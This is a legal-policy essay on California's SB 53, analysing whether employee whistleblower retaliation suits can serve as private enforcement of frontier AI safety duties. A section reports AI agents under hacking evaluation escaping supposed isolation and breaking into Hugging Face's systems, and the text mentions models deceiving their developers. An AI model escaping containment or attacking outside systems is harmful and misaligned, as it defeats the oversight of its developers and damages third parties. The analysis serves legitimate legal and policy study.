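# Employee whistleblower lawsuits as private enforcement of frontier AI safety laws

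## Who may sue when an AI developer breaks a safety law

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, is a California statute on the catastrophic risks of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, which start to apply in 2027.

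Two chapters of SB 53 cover safety inside AI companies, and different people can sue under each. The transparency chapter, in California's Business and Professions Code, requires developers to publish safety protocols, follow them and report serious incidents. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty for a breach in court. The whistleblower chapter, in the Labor Code, forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger or a breach of those duties. An employee whose company punishes her for such a report can sue the company. Other members of the public, including people a dangerous model might harm, cannot sue under either chapter. Many American environmental laws let affected citizens sue polluters, but SB 53 has no such provision. The employee's suit is the only private suit it offers, and therefore the only one that could serve a similar purpose.

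The act followed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), proposed an approach it called "trust but verify". It grouped whistleblower protection with outside evaluation of models and public disclosure as transparency measures, and focused on how to get information out of companies rather than on who should enforce the rules.

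Wiener's new bill was cut further. A duty to use outside evaluators was added in July 2025 but dropped from the final text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Late amendments also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protection, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the resulting division of labour. Companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. These checks work only if officials can find out what happens inside the companies.

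### What the transparency chapter requires

The duties apply to two tiers of company. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, its documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical,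 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a grave crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the review before release, the use of outside assessors and the security of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The act sets no standard that the company must reach on any of the ten. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the minimum requirement was low because a company adopts a safety plan of its choice, changes it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it.

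The minimum is low but binding. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the act requires a large developer to carry out the practices its framework describes, not just disclose them. A company can amend the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Three further duties apply to all frontier developers, with some additions for large ones. A developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must publish a transparency report by the day of release. A smaller developer's report needs little more than the model's intended uses and restrictions and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments its framework calls for, their results, and the role of outside evaluators.

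The second duty concerns critical safety incidents, which a developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow, covering theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The definition also includes one category that requires no harm, in which a model deceives its own developer, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

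Third, frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

### The penalty and the attorney general's monopoly

A large frontier developer that breaks its framework, fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a forbidden statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The act does not define "violation", so the number of violations in a long-running breach could be disputed. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the best-known developers.

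Smaller frontier developers owe some of the duties in SB 53 and are covered by its whistleblower chapter, but not by its penalty clause. An employee's suit is therefore the only court action that SB 53 itself provides against a heavily funded start-up with little revenue.

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General." *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a client alert in the National Law Review, concludes that the act creates no private right of action (a person's legal entitlement to sue over the breach of a statute) for noncompliance, but does give one to whistleblowers. The act provides for whistleblower suits somewhat indirectly. The whistleblower chapter does not expressly say that an employee may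 sue for damages, but it lets a covered employee petition for an injunction, allocates the burden of proof "in a civil action brought pursuant to this section", and authorises attorney's fees for a successful plaintiff, all of which presuppose a suit.

California's Unfair Competition Law allows private suits over unlawful business practices, but only by plaintiffs who lost money or property through the practice. SB 53 leaves remedies under existing law intact, so this route remains, but a resident who only fears what a badly tested model might do has no such loss and could not sue under that law.

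Illinois also gives its attorney general exclusive civil enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. New York's RAISE Act, unlike the other state laws in the CSIS comparison, has no whistleblower protection, so it gives employees no basis to sue. Federal law could also displace all three statutes. CSIS reports that the White House's March 2026 legislative recommendations call for a national framework that would displace state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

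### Which companies the duties reach now

California keeps no public register of frontier developers, and the revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so the set of covered companies can change every January. Brookings, another Washington research institute, estimated that the act covered five to eight companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI "and others" in a guide to the laws that it updated on 28 July 2026. Both lists are open-ended, so they do not conflict, but any current list should include xAI.

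A company can publish a safety policy without coming near the act's thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies, including Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere, but the policies were voluntary. The thresholds may also change. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and Ziosi treats the choice of which companies to cover as a design question California still faces. For now the act covers few companies, probably fewer than ten, which limits how many employees could bring the suit.

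### One breach, four kinds of enforcement

Suppose a large frontier developer's framework requires it to test, before each release, whether a model gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The company releases a model without running the test, and its transparency report lists the test as complete. The company has failed to comply with its framework and made a false statement about its compliance.

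Public enforcement means that a government official brings the case. The attorney general could sue for up to $1 million on each of the two violations, but would first have to learn of them. The transparency report looks complete. The company does not have to file an incident report, because the skipped test hurt nobody and so is not a critical safety incident. An outsider also cannot be sure that the published framework is the current one, because a company has 30 days to publish a change.

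The present attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). In September, Politico reported that he had opened an investigation into OpenAI over a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Unlike that breach, a skipped test would not be a public event.

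In a citizen suit, a member of the public takes the official's place and sues the violator to enforce the public law itself, usually for an order to comply or for penalties that go to the state. The plaintiff does not need the official's permission. A Californian or an advocacy group with this right could ask a court to make the company run the test, but SB 53 gives nobody that right. An outsider can still accuse a company of a violation. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and so SB 53, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied (Nolan, 2026). A court could settle such a dispute, but the group had no right to sue. The attorney general's office, which would decide whether to act,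 told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

Employees are in a different position. Suppose an engineer on the biological-risk team knows that the test never ran. If she reports this to the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with power to fix it, and the company dismisses her for it, she can bring a retaliation suit. That suit concerns her dismissal and does not ask the court to order the test. If the company does not retaliate against her, she cannot sue, however many tests it skips.

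The fourth kind of enforcement pays the informant. Under a reward programme, she tips off an agency and receives a share of what it collects. In a qui tam action, she sues in the government's name and receives a share of the recovery. SB 53 provides neither, so any penalty resulting from the engineer's report would go entirely to the state.

### The claim and its four premises

The case for treating the retaliation suit as a substitute for the citizen suit starts from a real overlap. A report that the developer has violated the transparency chapter is one of the two kinds of report that the whistleblower chapter protects, so a court hearing the engineer's case would also hear about the missing test. The court can make the company pay her lawyers, as in many citizen suits. When it considers a temporary order it must weigh the chilling effect on other employees, which is a public interest and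 not hers alone. The claim, then, is that suits by employees can do for frontier AI safety what suits by citizens do elsewhere. It needs four premises:

1. The law protects the people who can see a breach.
2. Their suit can be won in time to matter.
3. The suit, or the report behind it, corrects the breach.
4. Enough employees will report and sue.

The engineer easily satisfies the first premise because assessing the risk is her job, but the colleague who manages the launch calendar and saw that nobody had booked the test may not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that the late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. California's older, general whistleblower statute still covers other employees, which partly answers the objection, but contractors were removed from the new chapter.

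A test is most useful before a model is released. Employment cases are slow, and damages awarded two years later would do nothing about a model that had been in use all that time. The second premise therefore depends on how quickly a court will grant a temporary order and what the order can contain.

Most of the disagreement is likely to be over the third premise. The engineer only needs to have had reasonable cause to believe that her information disclosed a violation, so she could win without the court ever deciding whether the company broke its framework. The company could also reinstate her and still not run the test. A defender of the claim can answer that the report itself may lead to correction, since managers who know that it is protected may run the test, and an attorney general who receives it may sue. That is plausible, but the claim is weaker if the correction comes from the attorney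 general. The employee's suit is then supporting public enforcement, and the public still depends on the attorney general's discretion, which a citizen suit exists to get around.

The fourth premise concerns the number of possible plaintiffs. Any of many residents could bring a citizen suit, but a retaliation suit needs an employee at one of a few companies who sees a breach, reports it, is punished for it and is willing to sue a former employer. From 1 January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the employee reports his office has reviewed. This will be the first official information on how often employees come forward, though it need not cover retaliation suits or reports that employees make only to their managers.

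## Which reports the law protects, and whose

The engineer who reports the skipped biological-weapon test can sue over her dismissal only if the law protected her report. Section 1107.1(a) of the Labor Code, the core of SB 53's whistleblower chapter, sets the conditions. Her employer must be a frontier developer, and she must be a covered employee. Her report must concern a serious danger or a breach of the transparency chapter, it must go to one of four kinds of recipient, and she must have reasonable cause to believe it. A report that meets these conditions is a protected disclosure, and the company may not punish her for it. If any condition is not met, she may still be able to rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, which protects employees in every industry but only when they report a breach of law.

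### Who may speak

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." An engineer who tests models for dangerous capabilities fits the definition, but the California Legislature did not list which jobs qualify. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes a narrow reading that covers only the safety team, or only those members of it who work on catastrophic risk. A broader reading would cover a large part of the company, including everyone who works on information security. LawAI expects most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way to qualify, but says a court may have to decide.

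The broad reading draws on a difference in how the act's two chapters define a critical safety incident. In the transparency chapter, theft of a model's weights is an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury." The whistleblower chapter, which is in the Labor Code, adds "damage to, or loss of, property." A theft that hurt nobody could still cost the company a great deal of money. The company would not have to report that theft to the Office of Emergency Services, but the security engineers whose job is to prevent it have a good claim to be covered employees, because they are responsible for the risk of a critical safety incident as the Labor Code defines it.

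A frontier developer must notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by writing to each of them every year and getting an acknowledgement. A company that chooses to write must decide which employees it considers covered, and its mailing list would be useful evidence in a later dispute.

An employee's protection also depends on facts about her employer that she may not know. The whistleblower chapter binds only frontier developers, and companies do not always publish how much computing power they have used in training. LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, while Brookings and METR each listed more. LawAI adds that the Labor Code governs only employment contracts under California law, so a safety researcher who works for a frontier developer in London may have no claim.

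The colleague who manages the launch calendar, and who saw that nobody had booked the test, is probably not a covered employee even on a generous reading, but Section 1102.5 still protects her. A large developer's framework is binding, so skipping a test it requires violates state law, and any employee may report such a violation. Section 1107.1(j) preserves the rights of "employees who are not covered employees" to report violations of the act. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, an article for Tech Policy Press, found that clause unclear and took it as an admission that the law leaves many AI workers out. LawAI takes it as confirmation that every employee may report a breach of SB 53, and the wording supports LawAI. Neither section would protect the colleague if she reported a danger that broke no rule, for example by telling the attorney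 general that the model was dangerous without a test the framework had never required.

Contractors are in a weaker position because both sections protect only employees. Developers often hire contractors as red-teamers, who deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it can do. To be protected, a contract red-teamer would have to argue that she is legally an employee, whatever her contract calls her. LawAI thinks this argument is possible for someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, agree that a good lawyer could make it for certain contractors. California law helps because it generally presumes that a paid worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. A developer might struggle to prove that about testing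 its own models. Someone who does a two-week job for each of several clients has a much weaker case, and a developer that drops her after an unwelcome report probably isn't liable to her under SB 53.

An outside evaluator cannot make this argument because she works for a separate organisation that tests the model. Ganz and Koch, who both work on AI whistleblowing, think evaluation organisations are best placed to oversee a model because they do not share insiders' conflicting incentives. But a developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop evaluators from taking a concern to its board, a regulator or the public. SB 53's ban on contracts that prevent protected disclosures applies only to contracts with covered employees.

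### What the report may be about

An employee may report that the developer has violated the transparency chapter. She does not have to show or estimate any harm. A missing transparency report, an unpublished change to the framework or a false statement about safety is enough. LawAI points out that an employee who reports her company's failure to disclose an incident on time is, in effect, also reporting the incident.

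A covered employee may also report that her company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, provided that the danger stems from a catastrophic risk. The company need not have broken any law, and covering such reports is the main thing SB 53 adds to California's older protections. The definition of catastrophic risk limits this protection. Its threshold of more than 50 people counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 40 deaths and 15 grave injuries would meet it. All the harm must arise from a single incident, so in LawAI's example, a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times might not qualify.

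The incident must also be of a listed kind, and the list omits most crimes that people commit using a model as a tool. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. LawAI observes that if a criminal directs the attack, the risk falls outside the definition no matter how large the damage. But expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction counts regardless of who asks for it. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form, and from the federal government's lawful activity. Luskin objects to the federal exclusion, citing the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful and caused deaths and lasting harm to health.

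The whistleblower chapter covers more models than the transparency chapter. In the transparency chapter, a catastrophic risk must come from a "frontier model", one above the act's computing threshold. The whistleblower chapter, which is in the Labor Code, refers to a "foundation model", meaning any model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, with no minimum computing power. The employer must still be a frontier developer, but an engineer there can report the danger of a small general-purpose model even if the company's framework need not apply to it. She could not use this ground to report a specialised system that only designs proteins, because it is not designed for general output.

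If the engineer concludes that a flaw in a model could kill 40 people, her report, taken literally, is not protected as a warning of catastrophic risk. A risk to exactly 50 would not be enough either. LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented and compares it with New York's general whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to a single person. But such estimates usually come with a range. If her reasons for expecting 40 deaths also make 60 a real possibility, she can reasonably believe that there is a foreseeable and material risk to more than 50 people. If the company's framework promised to fix such flaws before release, she can report the broken promise, and no threshold applies. An employee who is confident that the number is 40, at a company that has made no such promise, is in the hardest position. She would have to look to other law, such as the common-law claim for dismissal contrary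 to public policy, which Luskin thinks gives AI employees in California significant rights.

The law protects employees who report a skipped test or a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, but some critics read the subject condition more narrowly than its words require. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, employees gain protection only if the problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. Luskin likewise treats the definition of a critical safety incident as a limit on what an employee may report, but the whistleblower chapter uses that term only to define who is a covered employee. When the newspaper asked Senator Wiener whether the law protects reports made before harm occurs, he answered, "I think it would be before or after," and the text supports his answer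 for both kinds of report.

LawAI identifies a more serious gap. The act does not protect an employee merely for warning of the risk of a critical safety incident. For example, an engineer who fears that weak security could let thieves steal the model weights, and that one person could die as a result, is protected only if she can show a breach of the framework or a catastrophic danger.

### Who must receive it, and how sure the employee must be

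A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Luskin asks whether the act means California's attorney general or that of the United States, but the answer matters little because the U.S. attorney general is a federal authority in any case. It matters more that the act does not define "federal authority." Both Luskin and LawAI doubt that the term includes members of Congress.

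The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, although companies must send it their incident reports and members of the public may do the same. An employee who writes to that office has to rely on section 1102.5, which protects reports to any government agency, but only about violations of law. A colleague who receives a report must be a covered employee too, so an engineer who reports a danger to human resources rather than to her own superiors may be telling someone who is not on the list.

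An employee may use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. Existing law requires the attorney general to keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the bill. LawAI's complaint that the outside channels carry no confidentiality requirement is therefore not quite right for the hotline. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act. The attorney general may still share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

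Neither section protects a report to a journalist, even when harm is imminent. In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders and others who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on the dangers of advanced AI. A covered employee who published such a letter today would have no claim under SB 53 if her company dismissed her for it. If she had also written to the attorney general, the company could argue that it dismissed her only for the publication, and the court would have to decide whether the publication or the report to the attorney general led to her dismissal.

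The law protects a mistaken report if the employee had reasonable cause to believe it. Suppose the biological test did take place, at an outside laboratory that filed the results under another project's name. If the records open to the engineer showed no test, and her manager could not point to one, she had reasonable cause to believe that the company had skipped it, and the law protects her report. She would probably lose that protection if she had relied on a rumour that one message to a colleague would have disproved. As the section is worded, this allowance covers only mistakes about what her information discloses. It does not help someone who reasonably but wrongly believes that she is a covered employee or that the official she reports to is on the list.

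Critics and defenders disagree about how demanding this standard is. LawAI describes it as friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with existing California law. Luskin objects that employees must show more than a good-faith belief and that the risk must be foreseeable and material. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The section requires a reasonable belief that a danger exists, not proof of the damage, and a danger can exist even if the harm never occurs. LawAI raises a more modest concern that is harder to answer. Because risks from AI are new and uncertain, few people can say whether a given flaw threatens 30 lives or 300, and an employee who cannot tell whether a risk is large enough to qualify may keep quiet.

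A large frontier developer must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, send monthly updates on its investigation to the employee who reported, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. The standard for using this internal channel is lower than the one in section 1107.1(a), because an employee needs only to believe in good faith that her information indicates a danger or a violation. LawAI points out that an employee with a sincere but poorly founded worry can therefore use the channel properly, yet has no claim under section 1107.1(a) if the company works out who she is and punishes her. The act does not expressly bar a company from trying to identify her, which is easier when fewer people have access to the channel.

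### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. Suppose someone on OpenAI's staff had reported the break-in to the attorney general or to a manager before the company made it public.

A covered employee could have reported the break-in as a danger. The damage probably fell far short of the catastrophic threshold, but the conduct was of a listed kind, an attack without meaningful human oversight. Someone who has watched agents leave their test environment and attack one company has grounds to believe that similar agents could attack a hospital network or a payment system and do far more damage. A real incident also makes the danger "specific", as the section requires, while a high score on a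 hacking test may not.

She might also have been able to report a breach of the transparency chapter, if the company's framework promised containment measures that the test lacked or the company had made a false statement about them. It is less clear whether the company had to report the break-in as a critical safety incident. Unless the break-in caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, only the category for models that deceive their developers could apply, and that category makes an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior." A hacking test is meant to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exception may not apply if the agents also deceived the people running the test. The report would still have to describe actual deception that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

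An employee with no safety role would have been protected only if her report concerned a violation of law. Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime, but computer-crime statutes generally punish people who gain access knowingly or intentionally, and a company can reply that nobody intended its agents to attack an outsider. Her report would have been more likely to be protected if it had concerned the framework. The choice between these grounds would matter less to a covered employee, who could rely on the danger alone.

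### How the protected group shrank

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected any employee, contractor, adviser or board member who reported a risk of serious harm, according to a comparison in the San Francisco Public Press. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, began almost as broadly. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, preserves an early text that protected everyone who worked for a developer for wages. The text also treated corporate officers as employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm." When the Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 8 April, it had received no timely opposition. The committee argued for the protections, saying that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate AI systems without information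 from insiders.

On 2 September 2025 the bill still protected "employees and contractors", according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor. By 5 September it no longer listed contractors, advisers or officers. The requirement that a person's work involve assessing, managing or addressing risk, which in March had applied only to outsiders, now applied to the company's own employees too. The drafters had also replaced "involved with" with "responsible for", which suggests a closer connection to the work.

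The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the 11 September hearing, lists the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns." The list does not separately mention the new limit on which employees are protected, although the analysis gives the definition in its summary of the bill. The floor analysis of the same version, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), still summarizes the bill in the old terms, as protecting "an employee" who reports a "critical risk."

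Other changes between March and September widened the protection. The threshold fell from more than 100 people to more than 50. Employees could now report any breach of the transparency chapter, not only false or misleading statements about managing the risk, and they could report to their superiors. The ban on gagging rules and policies now covered contracts too.

It remains unclear who asked for the September amendments. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office would not name those involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, explained the amendments by saying that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the damage insiders could do by revealing proprietary information, and that the more people the law protected, the more might use it unfairly.

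### Whether the narrow scope is justified

The best argument for limiting which employees are protected is that it should improve the quality of reports. LawAI, though critical of the scope as a whole, accepts that the people responsible for critical safety incidents are probably the best placed to judge them. Claiming that a model could help someone kill more than 50 people requires technical judgement, and the attorney general's office will have little capacity to sort sound warnings from confused ones. This supports restricting who may report a danger, but not excluding red-teamers and outside evaluators, whose work gives them the same knowledge as the employees the act protects.

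Gandhi's argument about trade secrets is weaker, because the act already limits who can receive a protected report. Every protected recipient is a public official or someone inside the company, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. Protecting a contractor who tells the attorney general about a danger would not protect her if she told a competitor or a newspaper. Gandhi also said that companies did not want whistleblowers to drag them into disputes "in public or in private." That concern is reasonable, because a larger protected group would produce more lawsuits, some of them weak.

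The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed any special rule for AI. In a joint letter reproduced in the analysis of the 5 September version, they argued that existing law already protected employees who report illegal acts, which gave everyone a clear standard. They called "danger" a subjective test in a field where researchers may disagree about what is risky. They were partly right, because once SB 53 made a company's framework binding, section 1102.5 would have protected employees who reported a breach of it, even without a new chapter in the Labor Code.

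But a company with a weak framework can follow it faithfully while running a serious risk. Newsom's expert group foresaw this problem in its 2025 report, noting that conduct that clearly poses a risk "may not violate any existing laws." With no violation to report, employees at such a company can be protected only for reporting the danger itself, and that protection extends only to covered employees. It therefore excludes a model trainer or product manager who sees the danger and, on the narrow reading of the definition, a security engineer as well.

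## What the employee must prove and what the court can order

Suppose the engineer who reported the skipped biological-weapon test meets every condition in section 1107.1(a), and her company fires her three weeks later, citing weak performance. Employers seldom admit to retaliation, so her case depends on how much she must prove about the company's motive and how much the company must prove in reply.

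### The contributing-factor test

Under Section 1107.1(g), the engineer must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that retaliation for her report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. If she succeeds, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons independent of the report. This requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than hers but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

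The Legislature took this wording almost unchanged from section 1102.6, which it added to California's general whistleblower law in 2003 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. For years afterwards, many courts overlooked section 1102.6 and used a test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 federal discrimination case. Under that test, the employer only had to offer a legitimate reason for its action, and the employee then had to prove that the reason was a pretext. An employee with a mixed record could easily lose, because the employer's criticism of her work might be true.

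The California Supreme Court ended this practice in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022). Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's stores. By his account, his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades nobody had ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson refused and complained to the company's ethics hotline. PPG eventually stopped the mistinting but left the supervisor in charge of Lawson. Lawson was missing his sales targets, and PPG fired him in 2017. A federal judge dismissed his retaliation claim before trial because he could not show that PPG's complaints about his performance were a pretext.

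The Supreme Court held that he did not have to show this. An employer can have both a genuine and a retaliatory reason for a dismissal, and the employee meets her burden if the retaliatory reason played any part. The same rule applies when a judge decides whether a case should go to trial. PPG objected that too many weak claims would reach trial. The court replied that an employer could still win before trial on a strong enough defence, and that any complaint about the low threshold should go to the Legislature. Because section 1107.1(g) repeats the language the court interpreted, judges will very probably read it the same way. The engineer could then win even if some of the criticism of her work was fair.

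The engineer must still prove a retaliatory motive, although the U.S. Supreme Court later dropped that requirement for a similar federal law in *Murray v. UBS* (2024). Anonymity can make motive harder to prove. If an anonymous channel kept her identity hidden, the company can say that nobody who decided to dismiss her knew she had made the report. If the company merely suspected her, or expected her to report and acted first, section 1107.1 may not help, because it forbids retaliation "for disclosing" information. Section 1102.5 expressly covers suspected and expected reports, and protects an employee who refuses to take part in a violation.

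Most of her evidence will be circumstantial. Smith (2026), in *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, a guide by a lawyer who represents employees, mentions the timing of the punishment, a working relationship that worsened after the report, changing explanations, and better treatment of comparable colleagues. Punishments short of dismissal, such as an undesirable transfer, can also count, so a company that moved the engineer off pre-release testing might be liable even if it kept her on full pay.

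Smith also writes that since 2024 the law has presumed retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of the report. That would help an engineer dismissed three weeks after her report, but neither section 1102.5 nor section 1107.1 contains the presumption. It appears in other provisions, including section 98.6, which protects employees who assert certain Labor Code rights. She could also sue under section 98.6 and argue that the presumption applies, but a court might not agree.

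The protection for reasonable mistakes also covers mistakes about the law. *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)* (Ettinger, 2025) describes a case in which an employee accused his company of breaking the Equal Pay Act by paying him less than others who did similar work. He was mistaken, because the act covers only disparities based on gender, race or ethnicity. The appeal court still held that a reasonable belief was enough. An engineer who misreads an ambiguous promise in her company's framework should have the same protection.

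Judges have already applied these rules to a neighbouring industry. In June 2026 a federal court in California refused to end a case against Transdev, which had dismissed a roadside assistance specialist for driverless vehicles after the specialist reported a dangerous street takeover. According to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), the judge found genuine disputes over whether the report was protected and whether the company's stated reasons were true.

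### When the company would have dismissed her anyway

An employee can prove that a protected report contributed to retaliation and still receive neither damages nor lawyers' fees. D'Andre Lampkin, a Los Angeles sheriff's deputy, questioned a man who turned out to be a retired deputy, and reported the encounter to his supervisor. He alleged that the man's friends then had him suspended, his home searched and his medical benefits cut off. The jury found that his report was protected and had contributed to his treatment, but that the department would have done the same without it, and awarded no damages. The trial judge still ordered the county to pay $400,000 towards his lawyers' fees, but the California Court of Appeal reversed that order in *Lampkin v. County of Los Angeles* (2025). It held that an action is not "successful" if the employer proves this defence and the employee obtains no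 relief.

The judges relied on *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs*, in which another panel decided in 2024 that the defence bars all relief, including a declaration that the employer retaliated. Under California's discrimination law, by contrast, an employer that proves the same defence avoids damages, but the court may still issue a declaration or an injunction and award fees. Section 1107.1 uses the same burden-shifting language as the general whistleblower law and also refers to a "successful action", so *Lampkin* probably applies to AI employees too.

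The company's best evidence would be a document that predates the report, such as a reorganisation plan that already marked the engineer's post for closure. The company might also say that it dismissed her for copying confidential files. Section 1107.1 is better for her here because it lacks section 1102.5's exception for an employer's action against someone who violates trade-secret confidentiality. That difference could be important when the proof of a skipped test consists of internal logs and capability results, although the company could still argue that it dismissed her for how she gathered the evidence, not for the report.

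### The temporary order

An employee who has started a lawsuit or administrative case under section 1107.1 can petition the superior court, California's trial court, for a temporary order. She may file in any county where the violation allegedly happened or where the company does business, and she must have the company notified. Subdivision (h)(4) requires the judge to issue "appropriate injunctive relief" if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred.

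That standard is much easier to meet than California's usual test for a preliminary injunction. Judges normally weigh how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. Dismissed employees often struggle to show enough harm, because a later award can replace lost wages. Under section 1107.1, the engineer does not have to show that she will probably win or that money would be an inadequate remedy. The judge must also weigh the chilling effect on her colleagues.

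Subdivision (h)(2) allows any temporary relief the court considers "just and proper", but under (h)(4) relief "shall" follow from reasonable cause. The most natural reading is that reasonable cause obliges the judge to order some relief but lets the judge choose what kind. A company will probably argue that "just and proper" restores the ordinary weighing of harms, especially if the engineer wants access to unreleased models again. A judge might compromise by ordering the company to keep paying her without restoring that access. That would protect her income, but she could no longer see whether the company was running its tests.

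The order lasts until a court or the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces the Labor Code, has decided the case, or until a date the judge sets. An appeal does not suspend it. This matters most for reinstatement, because in California an appeal ordinarily suspends an injunction that compels a party to do something. Without this rule, a company could keep the engineer out of her job for a year or more by appealing. The company can still discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her claim, which may lead to a second dispute over whether a new complaint about her is unrelated.

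Sections 1102.61 and 1102.62, the model for these provisions, offer the same kind of order to any employee who sues under section 1102.5, so a colleague who manages the launch calendar could also seek one. Because a judge can rule on a petition within weeks, the order is the part of the suit most likely to have an effect before a company's next release.

### Fees and the lawyer's decision

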